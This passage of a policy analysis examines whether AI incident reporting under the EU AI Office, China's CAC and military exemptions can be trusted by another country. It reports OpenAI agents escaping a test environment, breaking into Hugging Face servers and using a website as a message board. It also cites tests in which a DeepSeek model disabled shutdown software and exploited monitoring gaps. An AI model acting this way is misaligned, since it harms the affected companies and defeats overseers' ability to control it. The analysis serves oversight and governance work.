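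It is unclear whether any Chinese developer received a request. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Commission did not name the companies, although Virkkunen said they were located across the world. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some of the Asian companies may well be Chinese, but Japan and South Korea have developers too. Even if a Chinese company received a request, the request may have concerned only copyright, so C cannot conclude that the AI Office has asked any Chinese developer about safety.

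In October, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were named as recipients of information requests from the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to the summer's incidents and adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. C cannot read the companies' answers. Nemko Digital, a certification business, points out that the Commission has asked for information and has not published any findings.

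### What the AI Office knew about the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office may have known earlier. A later Euractiv article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, confirms that OpenAI reported the attack to the office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, so in OpenAI's case the official presumably meant before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

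If the official was right, OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but the AI Office failed to tell the public or even the politician who follows its work most closely. The AI Office may have had good reasons to wait, since OpenAI was still investigating and was about to publish its own account. But a government that relied on the AI Office for news of incidents would have heard nothing about this one.

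Lawyers disagree about how far the reporting duty extends. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this attack but that the rule may not cover future incidents. The Act mainly regulates models that a company has put on the European market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack and that the reporting rules may not cover it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape during testing.

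The definition of a serious incident is also poorly suited to early warning, because an escape that has not yet harmed anyone probably does not count. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their test environment. Another alert followed on June 27, and staff decided that the test could continue. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. A report in May could have given the AI Office several weeks to ask questions.

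In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI described the RubyGems activity as harmless and could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be narrowly interpreting its duty to report.

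The spokesperson's confirmation is useful to C because it names a developer and shows that the AI Office had no formal report of a known incident. Of these three incidents, OpenAI formally reported only the one that was hardest to dispute. Three cases are too few to estimate a, and the law may not have required reports of the other two.

### A regulator inside the Commission

Legally, the AI Office has almost no independence from the Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Office depends on the Commission's budget, its head has no protected term, and the commissioners can overrule its staff. National authorities have more protection, because Article 70 requires them to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. This requirement does not cover the AI Office, although the Office has sole authority over general-purpose models.

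The Commission has demanded more independence of national regulators than its own AI Office has. In 2010, it won a case against Germany over regional governments' supervision of data protection authorities, which EU law required to be completely independent. The Court of Justice held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach that requirement, a test the AI Office would fail.

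This arrangement can reasonably be defended. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the 27 commissioners, one from each member state, decide collectively. No president or prime minister can order the AI Office to suppress a report, as a minister might in country A. The Commission has also enforced competition law under the same arrangement for decades and has imposed fines of billions of euros. The Commission therefore has considerable legal independence from national governments, even though the AI Office has little independence from the commissioners.

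But commissioners have their own political aims. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) presents AI as a technology that could reshape entire industries and the public sector, and the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. It may hesitate to publish a finding that would frighten customers away from AI or provoke a trading partner.

The effect probably depends on where the developer is based. The Commission has little industrial reason to protect OpenAI, but it has considerable reason to protect Mistral, the French company and Europe's main competitor in advanced models. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models during the negotiations on the Act. C should therefore find an announced incident at Mistral especially convincing and a clean record there less convincing.

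The Parliament gives C some protection against a lenient Commission. It approves the commissioners, shares control of the budget and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it has never done so. Its ordinary tools are milder. In May 2026, five members from different political groups wrote to warn the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Parliament also passed a resolution calling for full enforcement of EU law on AI and copyright, to which the European Commission (2026) had to reply formally. Such pressure can make the Commission explain itself, but it did not get Benifei the news about Hugging Face any sooner.

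National authorities mostly enforce the rules for AI products, not those for general-purpose models, so dividing power among 27 states helps less than it might seem. Many states were also late. Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Each state does have a seat on the European AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before it evaluates a model. A cover-up is harder when 27 governments know that something is wrong, although the confidentiality rules in Article 78 bind their officials too.

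### Pressure from Washington

The Commission's most difficult cases will involve American companies. In July 2026, it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Researchers and campaigners, evidently fearing that the Commission might hesitate, then urged it to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve".

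The evidence so far is mixed. The EU's AI Omnibus amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). American pressure may have contributed, but European companies also wanted a delay and the technical standards were not ready. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

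Virkkunen has publicly answered that the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Its actions give this some support. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images made with the company's AI tool, Grok. It then sent its first requests under the AI Act about a month after Trump's threat. But the Commission risks little by sending a questionnaire. A large fine for an American developer, or an order to withdraw its model, would be a much better test of whether Washington can influence enforcement.

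### What the Court of Justice can do

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They have often ruled against the Commission. In 2009, it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position. The General Court annulled that fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. C can therefore put considerable trust in a finding that the courts have upheld, but it may have to wait many years for one.

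National governments choose the Court's judges by common agreement for renewable six-year terms. The Court keeps its votes secret and publishes no dissents, which protects judges who hope for another term because a government cannot easily find out how its own nominee voted.

Courts can delay a disclosure as well as protect it. In September 2023, the president of the General Court temporarily suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site, because publication could have done irreversible harm if Amazon later won its case. The vice-president of the Court of Justice restored the duty six months later. An AI developer could try the same argument, and six months would be a long delay for information about a model already in use.

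The courts are less useful to someone who wants the Commission to publish more. EU citizens and residents have a right to request its documents, but it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, and judges have allowed it to presume that whole categories of investigation files are confidential. Courts do sometimes overturn refusals. In May 2025, the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give a New York Times journalist text messages between Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer. The journalist did not get the messages as a result of the ruling, and the Commission said it did not hold them.

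Country C could go to court itself. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that Venezuela, though not a member state, could challenge EU sanctions that directly affected it. C would find it much harder to show that an unpublished incident report directly affected its legal position, and it would first have to know that the report existed.

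## China: regulators under Party leadership

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is an office of the Communist Party as well as a state agency. In 2022, a legal scholar looked for lawsuits against its national office and found none, even from Chinese companies. In the EU, by contrast, even a foreign state, Venezuela, has brought a case before the highest court. Developers must give the CAC a lot of information before they launch a chatbot, and it publishes very little of what it receives. China resembles country B in this, but its agencies compete with one another and punish companies in public, and unwelcome test results sometimes become public. C should therefore not simply apply B's numbers to China.

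### One office with two names

Jamie Horsley's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022) traces the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to the Party's propaganda system. The CAC's predecessor was an internet office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011. The internet office's first director also ran the Party's office for external propaganda. In 2014 the internet office merged with the staff of a new Party group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping. In 2018 the Party turned the group into a permanent commission. The State Council then described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" that comes directly under the Party's Central Committee.

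The CAC uses its state name when it fines a company or meets foreign officials, but in 2022 its website introduced the director first as a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department and third as director of the CAC. The CAC did not publish its budget, its internal structure or the yearly report on open information that other regulators produce. The commission above it had never reported holding a meeting. The Party chooses the head of the CAC and can overturn the CAC's decisions, so C can answer most of Gilardi and Maggetti's questions about formal independence without reading a statute.

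Few regulators have powers as broad as those of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Xia Hailong, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in Quartz's *How did China's top internet regulator become so powerful*, thinks no single department in the United States or the EU has comparable authority. According to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the CAC directs technical bodies including the national computer emergency response team and TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The CAC also licenses online news sites. The same office therefore oversees the people who write the safety tests, punishes developers who fail them and influences what the public can read about the results.

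The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shares some of this work. It is an ordinary ministry that regulates telecoms and software companies and is also supposed to help them grow. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a shared set of safety tests covering 31 risks. C would benefit if the centre published each model's scores. The ministry is less closely tied to the Party's central offices than the CAC is, but it has no more freedom to defy them, because a 2024 revision of the State Council law requires the whole cabinet to uphold Party leadership.

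### What developers file before a launch

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. Before offering the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot.

The developer first tests its own model. TC260's requirements, published in 2024 and later turned into a national standard, list 31 risks and require the developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. It must draw 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. The developer sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which examines them and passes the file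 to Beijing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also putting their own questions to the models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects.

On many subjects, this gives the CAC more information before a launch than California or the EU receives, but much of it concerns what a model says. The first group of risks in the standard covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A service could score very well under the standard and still be capable of breaking into another company's computers.

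C can read the list of approved services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. It gives little more than each service's name, developer and filing number. A separate register of algorithms briefly describes each algorithm's purpose. Neither includes the test results. The CAC can demand much more, including the sources and size of the training data, but the officials who receive the answers must keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential.

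The filing rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally. An April 2023 draft applied to research and development, but the final text exempts companies that do not offer the model to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer lost control of an unreleased model during a test, as OpenAI did, these rules would not require it to tell anyone.

A separate set of rules, on cybersecurity incidents, might require companies to report some AI incidents. Since November 2025, companies have had to report large cybersecurity incidents to the provincial CAC within four hours, or to other authorities within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. An incident is large enough if it leaks the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). California gives developers 15 days and sets its damage threshold at $1 billion. If an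 AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records, the hospital would probably have to report it. It is less clear whether the agent's developer would also have to, or whether a model deceiving its own developer without damaging anything would count as a cybersecurity incident.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | What the authorities receive | What C can normally read |
|---|---|---|---|
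| Software-flaw rule (2021) | Binding | Flaws in a company's products, within 48 hours | Flaws that somebody later publishes |
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Security assessment and algorithm filing before launch | Name of the service, developer and filing number |
| Incident-reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Larger cybersecurity incidents, usually within 4 hours | Nothing |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | Nothing automatically | The guidelines |
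| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Nothing automatically | The framework |
| Comprehensive AI law | Promised | Unknown | Unknown |

### New guidance and a promised law

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on September 14, 2026. The framework states in its preface that models have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace and that people may no longer be able to predict or control where this leads. This version adds a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and separate advice for developers, operators and users. Its principles also describe promoting AI innovation as the "first priority".

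None of this binds a developer. In a news interview transcribed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, describes the framework as guidance that regulators can nevertheless use as a ruler to measure companies. Foreign readers can easily miss that it is guidance. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) presents the framework as mandating broad controls, and an official in C who relied on that article would think Chinese law had become much stricter on loss of control than it has.

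The line between law and guidance is less firm in China than this suggests, because a company that depends on the CAC for its licence has good reason to follow the CAC's advice. Trivium China reports that in February 2026 the CAC called a large group of internet platforms to a meeting and demanded that they start a trial of its "negative list" for algorithms. But such informal pressure doesn't help C, which cannot tell from outside which recommendations regulators still insist on.

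China still has no national AI law. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, promised on November 3 that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. Wang also promised safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. So far, the autumn's announcements have added a plan for a law but no new duty to disclose. When a draft appears, C should check whether it requires developers to publish incident reports themselves. If it doesn't, the CAC will go on deciding what foreigners can read.

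China has no single AI statute, but it does regulate AI. According to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), Chinese authorities have written about 20 regulations related to AI since June 2025. Chinese legal scholars tend to present this approach as a balance between supporting AI and controlling its risks. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026), the law professor Zou Xuegeng discusses a clause on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026. The clause supports research and computing infrastructure and, in the same sentence, calls for stronger monitoring of risks. Zou argues that the law treats AI neither as a danger to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from rules.

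Some scholars have gone further than the government. In 2023, a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model law that proposed a national AI office and a licence for the riskiest products. The office would have given China a specialised enforcer, though still under Party leadership.

### Courts under Party leadership

China's constitution provides that courts decide cases independently, without interference from administrative bodies, organisations or individuals, but in practice this does not free judges from the Party. The Party's political and legal committees oversee courts, prosecutors and police together. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

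Chinese officials see this system as consistent with the rule of law. Xi has said that whether the Party or the law is greater is a false question, because the Party leads lawmaking and must itself act within the law. On this view, Party leadership prevents local officials and rich companies from corrupting the courts. The argument has some merit. Citizens have been able to sue government agencies since 1990, and some win. Reforms over the past decade have also made courts less dependent on the local governments they judge. But these measures help the centre control officials below it and give nobody a way to enforce the law against the Party leadership, so on the definition used here the system remains closer to rule by law.

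A court may decide that people cannot sue the CAC at all. Horsley found one judgment, from 2019, in which a court held that the CAC's Harbin branch was not an administrative organ subject to lawsuits. A year later, the Shanghai branch did appear as a defendant in a dispute over access to information, but the court dismissed the claim. Decisions from data security reviews are final by law. The Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that information produced by Party organisations is generally outside the rules on open government, so a journalist who wanted the CAC's file on an AI incident would have little basis for a claim.

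On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on how judges should decide private disputes over AI, including cases about face-swapping and cloned voices. An injured user might sue a developer and reveal facts in the process, as in the American cases, but C might not be able to read the judgment. The number of judgments that Chinese courts put online fell from about 19 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023. After lawyers protested, the Supreme People's Court said that it would publish more.

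### Ways to keep an incident quiet

The state can use secrecy law, among other things, to stop a report of an incident from reaching C. The revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are matters that do not qualify as state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. This broad category lets an official withhold a report without having to argue that releasing it would endanger the country.

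C cannot bypass the CAC by asking the developer directly. Under Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law, a company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. Companies also need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad for business reasons. If a Chinese model leaked patient records in C's hospitals and C's police asked for the server logs, the developer might have to refuse even if it were willing to help.

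Employees face more serious risks than companies do. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying to include passing on documents and data that bear on national security, and an engineer could not safely assume that this excludes a report about a dangerous model. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and could no longer travel freely. The restriction was probably meant to protect technology, but it also makes it harder for anyone at the company to speak to foreigners in private. Reporting to the Chinese state is much safer, and China's market regulator pays up to 1 million yuan for tips about serious violations in fields such as food and medicine.

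The state can also influence a developer from the inside. In 2021, a state-backed company linked to the CAC bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint a director. A regulator with ties to a director may learn of problems sooner, but it also has an interest in the company's reputation.

Censors can suppress information that still reaches the internet, sometimes before anyone in Beijing has decided that it should be secret. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. Later that month, the Supreme People's Court published a commentary arguing that the public might have been better off believing such "rumours", and after Li's death the police withdrew the reprimand. These corrections came after the information had lost most of its value as a warning.

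### The 48-hour rule for software flaws

No foreign researcher has been able to follow an AI incident report through the Chinese system. The closest comparison is the handling of software flaws, because the rules are public and one of the flaws became famous. The three agencies that police software (the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security) issued a regulation on software flaws in July 2021 that took effect in September.

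A company that learns of a security flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. It normally may not publish the flaw before a fix is ready, and it may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. The rules have a legitimate purpose, since criminals can exploit flaws published too early. The EU also requires software makers to report flaws to the authorities, within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting, whereas China's rule covers all flaws.

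Under the regulation, the ministry's platform passes each report to the police and to the national computer emergency response team, which the CAC directs. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the team's partners with access to the flaws it collected included an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. That agency, whose work includes breaking into foreign computers, could therefore see flaws before they were fixed.

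On November 24, 2021, less than three months after the rule took effect, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found an extremely serious flaw in Log4j, free software that programs all over the world use to record their activity. Chen reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, as security researchers everywhere expect one another to do. The flaw became public on December 9, and attackers began using it on a huge scale within hours.

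The industry ministry learned of the Log4j flaw from someone other than Alibaba Cloud. In late December, it suspended the company for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform for not reporting the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud said it had not understood at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve. Whether the reporting rule applied is debatable, because Log4j was Apache's product and the regulation only encourages people who find flaws in other people's software to report them. But Alibaba also used Log4j in its own services, which strengthens the ministry's case.

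If Alibaba had met the two-day deadline, the ministry would have known about the flaw by November 26, nearly two weeks before the public. The suspension cost the company little money, but it made clear whom Chinese companies should tell. The case also shows that extraction in China was below 1 even for a well-known company and an exceptionally serious flaw, though the penalty will have raised it since.

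None of this proves that Chinese intelligence officers use the reports in attacks. Microsoft noted in 2022 that Chinese hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and thought the new rule was probably a reason. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. An American government review board found no evidence that China had exploited early knowledge of Log4j. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use.

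There is better evidence that state security has affected what China publishes. The Ministry of State Security runs a national database of software flaws, and the security company Recorded Future compared its publication dates with those of the American equivalent. The Chinese database generally published flaws sooner, but it took unusually long to publish some dangerous ones, including some that Chinese hackers were using. Recorded Future published this finding in 2017. By March 2018, somebody had changed the dates on 267 of the 268 slowest entries, which hid the delays.

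The Chinese database was usually prompt and useful to C, but its entries came late when a flaw was valuable to the agency that ran the database. AI incidents could follow the same pattern. If a Chinese model unexpectedly proved able to break into banks, the CAC would see a safety incident while state security would see an opportunity, and C would probably hear of the discovery only after that opportunity had passed.

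### 857 models, 31 with safety results

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had one by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the review from a Reuters report.

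The companies may have tested many of the others privately. They must have tested services that went through the CAC's filing process, at least for the 31 risks on TC260's list. The count also includes small variants of the same model and releases from before the 2023 rules, so it probably makes the companies look worse than a count of major recent models would. It does not show how American developers would score by the same method.

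The count is therefore better evidence of how much developers publish than of how much they test. Grossman argues that a buyer who knows a result exists should assume the worst when the seller withholds it. C cannot confidently assume this about the 813 releases without published results, because Chinese law gives a developer with excellent results no reason to publish them. Since nearly all developers publish no results, C cannot use the lack of publication to identify those with something to hide.

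Some unfavourable results are published in China. In October 2026, a Chinese AI-safety group published tests of DeepSeek's latest model, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model had stronger controls than earlier versions, but it could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Censors evidently do not remove every embarrassing finding, even about a national favourite such as DeepSeek. But the group tested a model that anyone can obtain. An incident inside DeepSeek's own network would be much easier to conceal, and the authorities might care more about concealing it.

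### What the state has reason to find out

A ruling party determined to keep control of its society has good reason to worry about machines that nobody controls, and Chinese officials have repeatedly said so. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that TC260's first framework, in 2024, already described a future AI that copies itself and seeks power. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines in May that ask developers of AI agents to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. Chinese standards also allow companies to commission outside safety assessments.

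The state can also act on this worry faster than its counterparts, because no developer is likely to hold up the CAC's requests in court. If Xi's office wanted a model's complete training records by the next morning, it would probably get them. The obstacles are local officials who want credit for a successful developer and may hide its problems from Beijing, as China's cities hid some of their air pollution.

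As with country B, better information for Beijing helps C little while China releases so little of it. If p is 20 percent and China releases one in twenty of the serious incidents its officials learn of, doubling extraction from 45 to 90 percent would lower C's estimate after a clean year only from 19.6 to 19.3 percent. C still benefits in another way, because a government that knows about a dangerous model can fix it, which may lower the true chance of an incident even though C cannot see why.

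China names and fines companies. Trivium China reports that in April 2026 the country's market regulator announced fines totalling 3.6 billion yuan for seven platforms, including Pinduoduo, Meituan and JD, over "ghost takeout" violations. According to Mills, the CAC punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI that year for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes tougher enforcement, driven by the labelling requirements and industry-specific rules. China's admissions that these companies broke the law are believable, but C is more interested in loss of control than in missing labels.

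The CAC's best-known penalty is harder to interpret. In July 2021, it opened a security review of DiDi, a ride-hailing company, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange. DiDi may have gone ahead with the sale after the CAC asked for a delay. A year later, the CAC fined it $1.2 billion. The CAC published a list of violations but withheld the full decision, citing national security, and DiDi said it sincerely accepted the result. Horsley suspects that politics mattered more than data security. The violations could all have been genuine, since many Chinese apps collected too much data at the time. But outsiders cannot check, and C would face the same problem if the CAC announced a serious incident at a developer that had recently offended it.

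The CAC also reviewed two other companies in the same month and announced nothing when it finished. The two companies said only that they had corrected problems, without specifying them. The CAC therefore published part of its findings in only one of three reviews of similar companies.

Rivalry between agencies is the best reason to think the CAC could not easily hide everything. It competes for authority with the industry ministry, the police and the market regulator, and the Ministry of State Security keeps its own collection of software flaws. An industry ministry official who found that the CAC had missed a dangerous model could win credit by telling the leadership. This rivalry makes Beijing more likely to learn the truth, but it does less to make publication likely, because the agencies all answer to the same leaders. If three American states decide separately, at least one may well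 publish, whereas a single instruction from the Party's centre can stop every Chinese agency from publishing.

### Lenient for the sake of growth

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that the rules look strict but that regulators apply them leniently, a fault she thinks foreigners overlook. Regulators are lenient, she argues, because the government wants the industry to grow. The state funds AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so enforcing the rules harshly would harm its own investment.

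The 2023 draft of China's Interim Measures on generative AI would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version required only effective steps to improve the data and dropped the deadline. The cabinet put an AI law on its legislative agenda that year and was still promising one three years later. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports that Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the planning agency, described the aim in July 2026 as making AI, a "thousand-li horse", run both fast and steadily.

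Labelling fines and political tests are exceptions to this leniency. Regulators can be strict about what a chatbot says on Chinese politics while being relaxed about whether its developer has measured its hacking ability, because the Party sees political answers as an immediate danger and hacking ability mostly as a commercial advantage.

If Zhang is right, C may read of so few Chinese incidents mainly because nobody in authority has looked for them, which leaves little need to suppress reports. The effect on r is the same as if reports were suppressed, but the remedy is different. C might gain something by offering to share testing methods with the industry ministry, whereas demanding more openness would be useless if the authorities had no reports to disclose.

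Zhang also expects leniency to end suddenly. By her account, regulators held back for years before earlier campaigns against technology companies, until a crisis or a change of mood at the top persuaded the leadership that things had gone too far. Every agency then rushed to show its zeal. The CAC opened its review of DiDi during such a campaign, and a month after the fine, its officials were assuring the industry of their support, as The Record's *Chinese cyber agency signals support for tech industry* describes. If an AI accident in China set off a similar campaign, C might read of twenty incidents in a few months after years with hardly any. Most of that rise would occur because officials had started looking for incidents, though some would occur because they needed something to announce.

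## When the enforcing state is the one being assessed

A disclosure law works because someone outside the company can punish it for breaking the law. California's Attorney General can sue OpenAI, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. But much of what rival governments fear about each other's AI concerns military and intelligence uses, which the enforcing state itself has reason to hide.

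### Three kinds of worry

Country C may be worried only about the developer, for example because the developer's chatbot leaks hospital records. The enforcing state loses little by publishing such an incident, and its politicians may even win votes for it. C may instead be worried about a developer that the state wants to succeed, because the state has invested in the firm, hopes to export its models or needs it to stay ahead of a rival. Bad reports then harm the state too. Or C may be worried about what the state's own army or intelligence services do with AI. An enemy could learn from the published reports where a weapon fails, and the people who decide whether to publish may be the ones who caused the incident.

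The table shows the effect of a clean year in each case. Only release changes, while p stays at 20 percent and extraction at 0.8. The values are invented.

| What C worries about | Release (b) | Reporting rate (r) | Chance of an incident after a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | 0.9 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| A firm the state wants to succeed | 0.4 | 0.32 | 14.5% |
| The state's own military or intelligence use | 0.02 | 0.016 | 19.7% |

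Extraction probably wouldn't stay at 0.8 in the last row. A civilian regulator usually has no right to question the army, so it would learn almost nothing. The defence ministry would learn nearly everything but wouldn't want to publish it, so C would end up with very little in either case.

A defence ministry that leaves bad news out of a mandated report on military AI risks a penalty only if another part of the same state is willing and able to impose one. Otherwise, the mandate gives other states little reason to trust the report more than a press release.

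Armies often use the same models as everybody else, which helps C a little. If the civilian version of a model regularly deceives its operators, a military version built on it may well do so too, and C can read about the civilian version. But C can't learn from this what the army uses the model for or how much freedom the army gives it.

### What the laws leave out

Legislators have mostly exempted the state in advance. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a developer that sells the same model to banks and an army must still give the AI Office its documents on that model, although the office cannot ask what the army does with it. Mistral announced in February 2025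 that it would work with Helsing, a German defence company. If a purely military system of theirs failed badly in an exercise, the Act would not require anyone to report it.

The AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, wording that looks like a response to the Court of Justice. In October 2020, in a case about British intelligence agencies, the Court held that EU law still applied to a national law requiring private telecoms companies to hand over data, even if its purpose was national security. The exemption's wording makes it harder to bring military AI under EU law through the private company that supplies it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

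In the United States, the main obstacle is classification. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information if they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security. The order forbids classifying information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but the agency that might be embarrassed usually makes the first judgement. China has little need for an exemption, because its rules on generative AI cover services for the public, and its army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which the CAC has no power to question.

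American judges can review a claim of secrecy, but a case about an accident report made them cautious about doing so. In 1948, a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued for the Air Force's investigation report. The Air Force said that releasing it would reveal military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified text in 2000. It described an engine fire and safety modifications that the Air Force had failed to make, and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because even ordinary details of the aircraft might have seemed sensitive in the early 1950s.

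That may be a fair defence of the Air Force, but it is discouraging for C. An AI accident on a military network would produce the same sort of report, and C would have a weaker claim to read it than the widows had.

### How states have reported on their own forces

Biological weapons provide an unusually well-documented case of a state reporting on its own military. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly built an enormous programme. In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. From 1987, treaty members exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, but the Soviet ones left out the weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the outbreak only in 1992, after the Soviet state had collapsed. Two local pathologists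 had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these helped foreign scientists confirm the cause.

The American record of reporting civilian deaths from air strikes is better, though not good. In 2016, President Barack Obama ordered officials to publish yearly figures for strikes outside war zones. President Trump cancelled the order in 2019, but he could not cancel a 2017 statute that required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year. The Pentagon's counts were far below those of independent monitors such as Airwars. The New York Times sued for the underlying files and in 2021 published an investigation based on more than 1,300 of them. Many described faulty intelligence.

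The statute outlasted the executive order because the president couldn't repeal it alone, and the lawsuit made some of the detail public. C should look for both when it reads another state's rules on military AI. But the lawsuit took years, and outsiders already knew which questions to ask because relatives and neighbours had seen the strikes, while there are no such witnesses when a model misbehaves on a classified network.

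### Why an honest state might also say nothing

A state that is complying with an agreement often won't publish the proof, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two states that agree to limit their weapons must each see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying, but what they see may also help them attack. If proving compliance means showing more than a state safely can, the agreement fails even when both sides would have kept it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races before the Second World War and during the Cold War, and in Iraq.

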